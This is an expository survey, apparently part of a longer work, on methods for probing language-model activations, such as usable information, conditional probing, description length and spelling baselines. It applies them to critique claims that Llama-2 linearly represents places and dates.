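Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just published a definition that fits this purpose. They replace the all-knowing reader with a declared family of predictors, 𝒱, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains is the expected loss of the best predictor in the family:

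$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](T)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid X)$$

Here *f*[*X*](*T*) is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct answer given *X*. If the family contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, a spy could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message and the plain text have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans. For a reader who can't break the code, the encrypted message has almost no usable information. Decrypting it creates some, so the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information.

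A language model can do something similar with a name. No general rule gives Lima's latitude, −12, as a weighted sum of the letters in "Lima", but a weighted sum of the model's activation may give it. If so, the model has made the latitude usable to a linear predictor without adding information in the strict sense. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have a lot of total information but little that is usable.

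Xu and colleagues show that, for linear predictors and squared error, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target. A linear probe's R² therefore already estimates usable information.

The definition doesn't account for how many labelled examples the predictor needs. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the earlier analysis to include this. Its predictor starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a fixed number of examples. With very few examples, the predictor overfitted to BERT's activations and made worse predictions than if it had ignored the input. As the number of examples grows, the paper's measure approaches usable information for the chosen family of predictors. A claim about what activations add is therefore incomplete without the type of predictor and the size of its training set.

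### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's score can mislead, even when the scores measure usable information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't settle it. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would score lower than a probe on the words alone. The difference would be negative, even though the representation encodes exactly the part that requires context.

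Their solution is to give both probes the baseline. The baseline vector *B* might be the word's non-contextual embedding (its vector before the first layer). One probe receives *B* joined end to end with the activation *A*, and the other receives *B* joined with a vector of zeros.

$$\text{Conditional gain} = \text{Perf}([B; A]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Perf is the score on held-out data. The activation is no longer penalized for lacking information that the baseline already supplies, and it gets no credit for repeating that information. Garg shows that for numeric targets and linear probes, this measure is the increase in R² from adding the activation to the baseline.

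Hewitt and colleagues tested five properties in ELMo and RoBERTa with this method, using linear probes with the embedding layer as the baseline. The results for ELMo are in bits of usable information.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation to the governing word | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
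| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, the gap between the layers halves, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the first layer looked better partly because word identity is easier to read there. The main finding comes from the twelve-layer RoBERTa, where simple subtraction makes information about part of speech appear to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available from the word fades, while the information that depends on context stays accessible much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning didn't change the pattern.

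Conditional probing needs more care with place names, because most of them have several tokens. Suppose the probe reads the activation at the end of "Arequipa" and the baseline is the embedding of the last token, "ipa". Any information from the earlier tokens then counts as something the activations add, even if it is only a spelling cue. A fair baseline would have to include all the tokens of the name.

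### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to get from the activations to the labels. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The easier of the paper's two methods is the online code.

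Alice first sends a small block of labels with no help from the activations, which costs log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe, from the same random starting point, on that block. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a label at one half costs one bit and a label at one eighth costs three. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. In the experiments, the blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 50% and 100% of the data. Let *q*ᵢ be the probe after training on every block before block *i*, and let *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ be the activation and the label of item *j*. With *m* blocks and *n* labels in the first one, the total is

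$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{m} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

The code is short if the probe predicts well after few examples. Two probes can reach the same final accuracy but have very different code lengths if one needed far more examples.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is the non-contextual embedding.

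| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity would be negative, but the code for the random tags was 1.7 times as long. The probe had to see each word to learn its random tag, whereas it could learn the pattern in the real tags from a few examples. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different sizes and depths at this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

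They also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the embedding layer. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, a probe on the first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained model and 95.7% with the random one. The difference was much clearer in the online codes, which were 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 kilobits for the random one.

Description length is a good test for memorised labels, but not for reliance on spelling or phrasing. If names in "-burg" tend to belong to northern towns, a probe can learn this from a few examples, and the code will be short. A researcher could compute a second code from the lexical baseline and compare the two lengths. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that description length could serve as the score in conditional probing.

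### Random labels or poorer inputs

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that control tasks and control functions amount to much the same thing. They start by splitting a probe's loss into parts:

$$\text{Loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities *q* are from the true ones, *p*. A low loss can therefore mean that the activations are informative or that the probe has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang drew this distinction, which holds in this formula, although Pimentel and colleagues had called it a false dichotomy.

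Zhu and Rudzicz then subtract the loss on the real task from the loss on the control. The error in the resulting estimate is the difference between the two KL terms, plus constants, whether the control uses random labels or less informative inputs. Both kinds of control should therefore lead to the same choice of probes.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment supports this only weakly. They trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on English, French and Spanish and ranked them by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and by Pimentel and colleagues' gain. The rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe the agreement as high because switching between accuracy and loss within a single method gives correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low show that all the rankings are unstable, and that the two methods would often choose different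 probes.

The derivation also assumes complete randomisation, meaning that the control labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's design, however, an activation that identifies the word also determines its label. The final simplification assumes that a control function removes all information about the target. FastText vectors keep most of it, leaving only 0.23 of 3.03 bits unexplained in Turkish.

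Even if the two controls chose the same probe, their numbers would measure different things. Only the gain accounts for how well the words predict the real property, and so it alone would reveal that a probe applied to unfamiliar towns relies on the ending "-burg".

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A conditional gain of 0.10 is impressive if the most anyone could gain is 0.12, and poor if it is 0.60. Garg therefore places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a declared set of simple inputs reaches, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

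$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe scores 0 if it does only as well as the simple inputs, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and below 0 if it falls below the floor.

Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways when the target depends on both the simple inputs and a hidden quantity that the model has to infer from the rest of its input. First, the target may hardly depend on the hidden quantity, so the simple inputs are enough and the floor rises to the ceiling. This would happen with a list of towns in which every name ends with its country. Second, the input may reveal so little about the hidden quantity that no reader can do much better than the floor, so the ceiling falls to the floor. A list full of names like "Newtown", which many places share, would have this problem.

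Garg tested the method on small transformers that combine the results of simulated scientific studies. Each study reports an effect and its sampling variance. The model has to infer from the effects how much the studies truly disagree, so that it can weight them properly. The probe's target was the combined precision of the studies, and the floor used the sampling variances alone. Garg designed the simulation and so could compute the floor and ceiling exactly.

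On noisier studies than those in training, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, mainly because the data were less informative. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. *U* rose from 0.78 to 0.82, but the conditional gain, which Garg measured with linear probes, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Like the drop in R², that would have made the representation look worse.

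In language, the reference points have to be interpreted more loosely. The letters of a name contain everything the model receives, as Garg acknowledges, and a reader with perfect knowledge could get every latitude from them. By the strict definition, the floor would equal the ceiling, leaving no headroom. The floor Garg reports is what a predictor can learn from the letters using only the probe's training data. The headroom above it allows for whatever the model adds through computation or knowledge from its training.

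### One example, four scores

This example again uses a probe that sorts unfamiliar towns into five equally common regions, so control accuracy stays at 20%. A predictor that receives only the spelling provides both the floor and the baseline for conditional probing. The researcher tests two layers on ordinary town names, then retests the first layer on names that occur in several regions. The figures are invented, and all except *U* are percentages or percentage points.

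| Test | Floor (spelling only) | Ceiling | Raw score (activations only) | Spelling and activations together | Selectivity | Conditional gain | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, ordinary names | 60 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Layer 20, ordinary names | 60 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Layer 5, shared names | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 1 |

Raw score and selectivity both put layer 5 on ordinary names first, and neither takes account of the 60% that spelling alone achieves.

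The conditional gain is highest for layer 20. That layer has lost some of the spelling information but contains other knowledge about the towns, which shows up once the probe also receives the spelling. *U* gives this layer no credit because it compares the activations alone with the floor. Garg also defines a conditional version of *U*, which divides the conditional gain by the headroom and would give layer 20 a score of 0.67. With ideal predictors, the ordinary *U* never exceeds the conditional version, so it can understate but not overstate what the activations add.

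The shared names have the lowest raw score but the highest *U*. Half of these towns cannot be placed from the name, and layer 5 recovers everything that was available. Its conditional gain is 10 points on both shared and ordinary names, but another 20 points were available on ordinary names.

*U* depends on accurate reference points. When Garg applied the method to published probes on language models, he usually had no way to estimate the ceiling, because locating a city from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply. Garg therefore set the ceiling to 1, the highest possible value. This makes the headroom look larger than it is and can only lower a positive *U*. In the example, *U* for the shared names would drop from 1 to 0.17.

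An underestimated floor has the opposite effect. Suppose the predictor for ordinary names is too weak and gets only 50% from spelling when it could get 60%. The probe on layer 5 then appears to recover 20 of 40 points, and *U* rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Both errors together would give 0.40. The errors can partly cancel, but they may not, and Garg treats the values for published probes as approximate.

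*U* also becomes unstable when the headroom is small. With a floor of 97% and a ceiling of 100%, a probe that scores 96% gets a *U* of −0.33, and one that scores 98% gets 0.33. It is then better to compare the raw score with the floor, as Garg does for probes that read a user's traits from a conversation.

### What counts as only the words

All of these methods except control tasks and description length need a baseline, and no formula determines which one to use. A probe on a named place has at least four candidate baselines.

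| Baseline | What the predictor receives | What a clear gain over it makes unlikely | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Short letter sequences in the name | Endings such as "-burg" | Word company, phrasing |
| Token identity | Which tokens make up the name, and in what order | Cues tied to particular tokens | Word company, phrasing |
| Static vectors | A fixed vector for each word or name | The name's usual word company | Phrasing, other words in the sentence |
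| Full wording | The whole text, as word sequences or a sentence embedding | Phrasing that this predictor can detect | Cues that only a stronger predictor can detect |

The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but the first three candidates contain the same information, since the letters and tokens determine each other and either one determines the static vector. They differ in what a predictor can learn from them. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes this point about features in general. Features add no information, but a predictor learns more easily from embeddings than from short sequences of words. The results on word identity and fastText show how large the difference can be.

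Garg recommends a nested series of baselines, each containing all the inputs of the one before. A researcher could start with spelling, then add token indicators, static vectors and finally the rest of the sentence. With ideal predictors, the floor never falls as inputs are added, but estimated floors sometimes do because extra inputs make overfitting easier. Garg also advises choosing the baselines before looking at the probe scores.

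The choice of description can change the conclusion. For one probe on a model that plays Othello, a richer description of the moves turned a positive *U* into a negative one. The choice mattered little for a chemistry model, for which Garg described each molecule in four increasingly detailed ways. The floor for one energy level rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, and *U* fell only from 0.86 to 0.82.

Static vectors are the hardest of the four to classify. They are fixed for each word, as the wording is, but an algorithm learned them from a large body of text, including sentences about where places are. If the conditional gain from adding activations to static vectors is zero, one researcher can conclude that the probe detects only which words occur together, and another that the static vectors represent geography too.

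Predicting from the full wording raises a similar problem, because the result depends on how capable the predictor is. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes language models for the capabilities that a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than a baseline that only counts words. The paper adds two more baselines, one using word sequences and one using E5, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector. E5 is a much more demanding comparison than counting words, but it is also a trained language model, so it is hard to describe its output as "only the words".

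A useful baseline has to be weaker than a second large language model that reads the same text. Such a model might match the probe exactly, which would leave no headroom even if both models contained an accurate map. How weak the baseline should be depends on the claim. A spelling baseline is enough to test whether a model recognises Lima or guesses from its letters. To claim that the model represents location beyond what word co-occurrence provides, a researcher also needs static word vectors in the baseline. For an object's location in a story, the baseline should include every mention of the object and the boxes, in order, but no predictor that works out the moves.

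## Reading location and date from the spelling of a name

The maps that Gurnee and Tegmark drew from Llama-2 are a natural test for a spelling baseline because the model received only a name in their main experiment. Apart from the probe's training labels, any clue to a place's location had to come from the letters of its name or from what the model had already learned about it.

### Six lists of names

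Gurnee and Tegmark collected about 187,000 names in six datasets. They saved the activations at each name's last token in every layer and trained ridge probes on them. The scores in the table come from the layer 60% of the way through Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 70B.

| Dataset | Names | Contents | Target | R², 7B | R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Cities, natural features and structures with at least 5,000 Wikipedia views in three years | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 |
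| US places | 29,997 | Cities, counties, zip codes, colleges, landmarks | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Schools, churches, bridges, public housing | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | People who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | Songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
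| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Two of the datasets are split to guard against leakage. The New York dataset keeps all the buildings of one complex, such as an airport, on the same side of the split, and the entertainment dataset does the same with all the works of one creator. Many titles are too generic to identify a work, so the model also received the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It".

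Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger versions of Llama-2 did better on every dataset. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network never raised R² by more than 0.02, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tried to limit how much the probe could memorise by giving it only the few directions along which the activations vary most. With a small number of directions, the probe put places roughly in the right order from north to south and from west to east, but it needed many more to get the coordinates right. They infer that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe uses its extra weights to convert it to degrees. But the result would look much the same if the directions with the most variation only separated regions of the world and did not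 encode positions within them.

### Words before the name

Gurnee and Tegmark recorded the activations again with different text in front of the names. Asking for the fact directly, as in "What is the latitude and longitude of", or hinting that the place was in the United States or in New York made little or no difference. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name, a new set for each name, lowered the scores by a surprising amount. Writing the names in capitals also lowered them, but less. The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop to the end of each headline and reading the activations there.

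The first result fits the idea that a model computes a place's location whenever its name appears, since the question that will follow is not yet in the input. The result fits a spelling cue equally well, because the letters of "Lima" are the same whatever question precedes them.

The random tokens are harder to interpret. They leave the name intact, so they would not affect a predictor that works directly from its letters. But the probe's input is an activation into which the model has mixed the earlier tokens, and this mixing could disturb spelling cues as easily as knowledge of the place.

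Writing a name in all capitals changes its tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that this interferes with the early layers, which combine the tokens of a name into a single entity. If so, part of the probe's score depends on the model recognising the name. A probe that relied on particular tokens would also score worse, because the tokenizer splits "AREQUIPA" differently from "Arequipa". None of these variations can show whether the probe relies on the model's knowledge or on the spelling of the name.

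### A map assembled from country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark worry that their own probe may rely on countries rather than letters. If the activations contain only a yes-or-no feature for each country, the probe can still learn where the countries are from its training data. Its best predictions would then put every place at the average position of its country's training places, as Barenholtz's predictor did. That predictor reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.911 for the probe on Llama-2-70B.

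A hypothetical control shows what the probe itself contributes. Each of 200 countries gets a random point on the globe, and the probe is retrained to predict that point for every place in the country. It is then tested on new places from the same countries. If the activations contain one feature per country, the probe learns each country's random point and gets a perfect score. If they contain only true latitude and longitude, a linear probe can stretch, tilt or shift the whole map, but it can't move Peru next to Japan and leave Chile where it is. Its R² would then average about 2/199, or 0.01, if all countries counted equally.

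Real activations may well contain both kinds of information. A high score on the random world would then show that the probe could have supplied the geometry, but not that it did. The control would be more informative for a probe restricted to a few directions, which has too few weights to store 200 unrelated positions. Liétard and colleagues shuffled coordinates city by city, which scatters each country's cities, so their control can't detect this problem.

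There is good evidence that models group places by country. Liétard and colleagues measured the similarity between the vectors of pairs of cities, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In BERT large, the average was 0.77 for two cities in the same country and 0.65 for cities in different countries. The corresponding averages in Word2Vec were 0.51 and 0.24, but in GPT-2 they differed by only 0.01. Barenholtz found that removing the directions associated with country names from static embeddings reduced a probe's performance more than removing those associated with any other category of words.

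Newer models also identify countries more accurately than cities when they have to answer in words. *GPSBench* (2026) gave models coordinates and asked what was there. They named the right country in 59% to 97% of cases and the right city in only 1% to 23%. These results show that a model can often name the right country with little precision below that level. They don't show that its activations contain only country-level information, because picking one city out of thousands is a harder task in any case.

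### Holding out whole groups

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this worry by removing one group at a time from the probe's training data: a country, a US state, a New York borough, a century, a decade or a year. If the activations had only a separate feature for each country, a probe trained without Peruvian places would have no useful weight for Peru's feature and would put every Peruvian place at about the same uninformative point.

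They scored this test with proximity error. For Lima, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lima than Lima's own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. An error of 500 km matters more on the crowded US East Coast than in Siberia, and the measure accounts for this. The table shows the averages for Llama-2-70B. The last column shows the share of the probe's advantage over chance that disappears, calculated as the increase in error divided by the difference between the ordinary error and 0.5.

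| Dataset | Group held out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group held out | Advantage over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 22% |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 18% |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 72% |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 1% |
| Entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 4% |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 6% |

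The error on world places more than doubled but stayed far below chance level, so the simplest version of the country explanation is wrong. In Gurnee and Tegmark's plots of the predictions, held-out countries lay in roughly the right direction from the centre of the training data but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned real spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates.

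This evidence is weak because the probe has learned from Chile, Ecuador and Colombia where South American or Spanish-speaking places are, so it can get the direction right if the activations indicate that a place is either of these. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this possibility when they say that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features might not follow national borders. They also conjecture that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and describes each place by its nearest points. A mesh with only a few points per continent would be hard to distinguish from a set of regional labels. Holding out a whole continent is a stricter test.

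The tiny losses on dates are less impressive than they look. A century in the middle of the range has neighbours on both sides in the training data, so the probe only has to interpolate. It can do this using features that change gradually over time, as naming fashions do. For example, a probe that relied on the sound of medieval names could place an unseen fifteenth century between the fourteenth and the sixteenth.

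Neighbouring countries can also share spelling patterns. "San" and "Santa" are common in place names from Mexico to Argentina, so a probe trained without Peruvian names could still classify some of them as Latin American. Holding out a country therefore weakens spelling cues but doesn't remove them.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test by holding out whole types of places and works, since a latitude probe might have combined one direction for cities with an unrelated one for lakes or buildings. The error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 on world places, but from 0.159 to 0.271 on entertainment. Shared spelling could help a probe on held-out types too, because a lake and a town in Finland both tend to have Finnish names. Gurnee and Tegmark also found that changing the value of a single neuron altered the decade Llama-2-7B predicted for a famous work, which is evidence that the model uses that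 neuron but doesn't establish what information the probes rely on.

### How names give away places and dates

The ending of a name is the most familiar clue to its origin. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the example of "-ovich", which is typical of Slavic names and points to Russia, Ukraine or Serbia. It also cites an earlier classifier, trained on short letter sequences in names from Wikipedia, that identified people's ethnic group with 85% accuracy. The method fails on names that many countries share, such as "Lee", and on neighbouring countries with similar naming traditions, such as Belarus and Ukraine.

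Inoshita compared classifiers trained on the characters of names with large language models at sorting names into 99 nationalities, 14 regions and 6 continents. The language models did better at every level, but their lead shrank as the categories became coarser. Inoshita concludes that character patterns are enough for coarse predictions, while telling apart nationalities within a region requires knowledge of the world. This matters for world maps because most of the variation in the coordinates lies between regions, so a probe can reach a high R² by placing each city on the right continent, even if it gets every city's location within the continent wrong.

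Writing systems are a strong clue in some datasets. English Wikipedia uses the Latin alphabet, so most of that clue is absent here, but accents such as the "ö" in Malmö may remain.

Some of the clues come from how Gurnee and Tegmark built the lists. About a quarter of the world places ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". To avoid reading the activation at a token that names a state, they rewrote such names as "Iowa's Dallas County". The last token is now "County", but the model can still carry information about "Iowa" forward to that token. Gurnee and Tegmark also noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country. The words "railway station" are therefore a clue that a place is in Britain, whatever comes before them.

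Place names in New York often contain a borough or a number. Manhattan's street numbers increase from south to north, so "125th Street" in a name gives the place's approximate latitude. A predictor can learn this kind of pattern from a few hundred labelled examples without any knowledge of the buildings.

The style of a person's name also hints at when they lived. A one-word name such as "Cleopatra" suggests antiquity and "Blanche of Castile" suggests the Middle Ages, while "Carl Sagan" is unlikely to come from either period. When dates span 3,000 years, separating these styles removes a large part of the squared error. Headlines differ from names because their words describe the event. One headline in the dataset mentions pilgrims who are "Socially Distanced", from which any reader can date it to 2020. A predictor can use the phrase as a spelling cue without knowing anything about the pandemic.

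### Name-based guessing in BERT

Before anyone probed Llama-2 for locations, researchers had found that language models use clues in the spelling of names. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) tested BERT on LAMA, a benchmark that turns facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences. When asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, BERT answered "French". But it answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Albanian" for Orane Demazis and "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez, all French-speaking actors.

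For most questions, the best guess based on the name is correct, so the benchmark score couldn't show how many facts BERT had stored. Poerner and colleagues therefore used two steps to delete the questions whose answers can be guessed from the name.

The first filter removed every question whose answer appears inside the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. It deleted 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For the second filter, Poerner and colleagues split each person's name into its parts and prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which each part is a common name. If the correct answer to the original question was among BERT's top three predictions for any part, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

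The table shows the percentage of the model's first choices that were correct, averaged over the types of fact. For the last row, Poerner and colleagues replaced the letters of the name with a vector for the entity that they had learned from Wikipedia and converted to BERT's format.

| Model | All questions | After the first filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
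| BERT large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT base, entity vector in place of the name | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

BERT base lost nearly a third of its score. Harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop, because the version without spelled names (last row) lost only about one point on the same questions. But the drop doesn't measure how many answers were guesses. BERT may have known that Jean Marais spoke French and also have associated "Jean" with French, and the filter deletes the question whether or not BERT knew the fact. The filter also relies on BERT's own associations, so a name that gives the answer away to another model may still be in the set.

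*A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) shows that, like the original BERT, models given extra facts did worse on the filtered questions. On the larger part of the benchmark, one such model, CoLAKE, fell from 28.8 to 20.4, and another, K-Adapter, fell from 29.1 to 23.0. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) still counts guessing from a person's name among the shallow heuristics that can produce correct answers.

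In these experiments the model produced the guess, so it must have used the name. Probes can lead to the same error in another way, because a probe trained on the researcher's labels can learn a link between spelling and place that the model never uses.

### Spelling floors for the six datasets

Deleting every name that hints at a location or date would leave little of Gurnee and Tegmark's data. In October 2026, Garg instead measured how well the spelling of the names predicts location and date. Garg counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name. "Lima", for example, contains "Li", "im", "ma", "Lim", "ima" and "Lima". Garg then trained three kinds of predictor on these counts (ridge regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network), chose the one that performed best on part of the training data and scored it once on the test data.

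The results can be compared closely with the published scores because Garg kept the original splits and checked that the strings matched what Llama-2 had received on all 186,669 rows, including forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg also retrained one of the original probes, on New York names and Llama-2-7B, and got an R² of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

| Dataset | Spelling floor (95% interval) | Probe, 7B | *U*, 7B | Probe, 70B | *U*, 70B |
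|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

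*U* is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers, with the ceiling set to 1. For world places and Llama-2-70B, the unrounded probe score gives

$$U = \frac{0.911 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} = \frac{0.301}{0.39} \approx 0.77$$

Moving the floor to either end of its interval changes this only to 0.78 or 0.77. A better spelling predictor could raise the floor further, but it would have to reach 0.91 from letters alone to bring *U* down to zero.

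The claim therefore still holds that Llama-2's activations contain more information about the locations of world and US places than the spelling of their names does. A probe could reach 0.91 entirely from knowledge of the places, even if the letters also provide part of the same information, so the floor of 0.61 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the probe's score comes from spelling.

The remaining claim is still weaker than the one about maps. Spelling often fails to identify the country, so a model that had learned the country of every place would easily beat the spelling floor. Barenholtz's country averages would give a *U* of about 0.9 with no information about where each place lies within its country. The spelling floor and the country holdouts test different explanations, and a probe that relied on regional labels could beat the floor and do fairly well on the holdouts.

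### Where the floor matches the probe

For New York City, Llama-2-70B scores inside the floor's interval and Llama-2-7B scores below it. Across that interval, *U* for the larger model ranges from −0.02 to 0.10. Because the largest model did relatively best on this dataset, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that larger models might just make better use of borough names and numbers. The borough holdouts support Garg's explanation, since the probe lost most of its advantage over chance when it had no training examples from the borough.

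Activations can add information beyond the spelling even when the probe scores below the floor. The last token of "Borden Avenue Bridge" is probably "Bridge" or part of it, and the activations there may have lost some of the letter information that the spelling predictor uses but gained information about the bridge learned in training. The published scores can't show whether this happened, so they neither support nor refute the claim about a city-level map. Conditional probing with the spelling as the baseline could detect such a gain.

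Historical figures and headlines fall in between. For the figures, spelling alone reaches 0.60, and Llama-2-7B recovers less than half of what remains. This weakens the near-perfect result of the century holdouts, because a gradual change in naming styles could partly explain it. On headlines, the smaller model scores only 0.11 above the floor and the larger one 0.30. The floor is the same for both models, so the improvement with size can't come from the headlines being easier to date.

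Entertainment has the lowest floor and the highest *U*, perhaps partly because Gurnee and Tegmark split the data by creator. All of Stephen King's books, for example, are on the same side of the split. A spelling predictor that learns in training to associate "Stephen King's" with the 1980s can't use this in the test, where every creator is new. Garg suggests this as a possible explanation for the floor of 0.16. A random split would probably raise the floor, because the creator's name would then indicate the right decade. The low floor therefore shows that spelling cues don't carry over well from one creator to another, but the strings may still contain cues to the date.

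The same split makes the probe's success more informative, since the probe can't have memorised the creators either. Even if the floor were at the top of its wide interval, *U* would be 0.71 for Llama-2-7B and 0.85 for Llama-2-70B. The model evidently contributes information, but this could be information about when Stephen King was active rather than when *It* came out. A predictor given only the average date of each creator's works would show how well a probe could do with that information alone, as the country averages do for places.

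### Tokens instead of letters

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a token baseline for the world places, on a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters. For each name, the study averaged the vectors of all its tokens and trained a ridge probe on the average. Before the first layer, where each vector depends only on token identity, R² was already about 0.45. The study then randomized the layers' weights 100 times while keeping the token vectors unchanged, and R² at the last layer fell to about 0.38.

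The probe did only slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones. By the final layers, the difference was about 25 times the typical variation between random versions, so the paper concludes that the model does learn to encode space beyond what the token vectors contain. That ratio shows that the difference is real, but not that it is large. Most of what the probe could read was available without any of the model's learned computation.

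A model this small is a poor guide to Llama-2-70B, which has over 400 times as many parameters and scores much higher on the same places. The small model's token vectors also contain more than spelling, because training adjusted each vector according to the words around its token. The 0.45 therefore partly reflects the words that appear near the names.

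## Word associations: how much static embeddings recover

Static embeddings isolate word co-occurrence better than a language model's own token vectors do, because the algorithm that builds them has no layers on top and learns only from how often words appear near one another.

### From co-occurrence counts to vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe the procedure in its simplest form. They took the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair occurs within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the resulting probability of words *i* and *j* together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ their separate probabilities. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The next step measures the departure from that:

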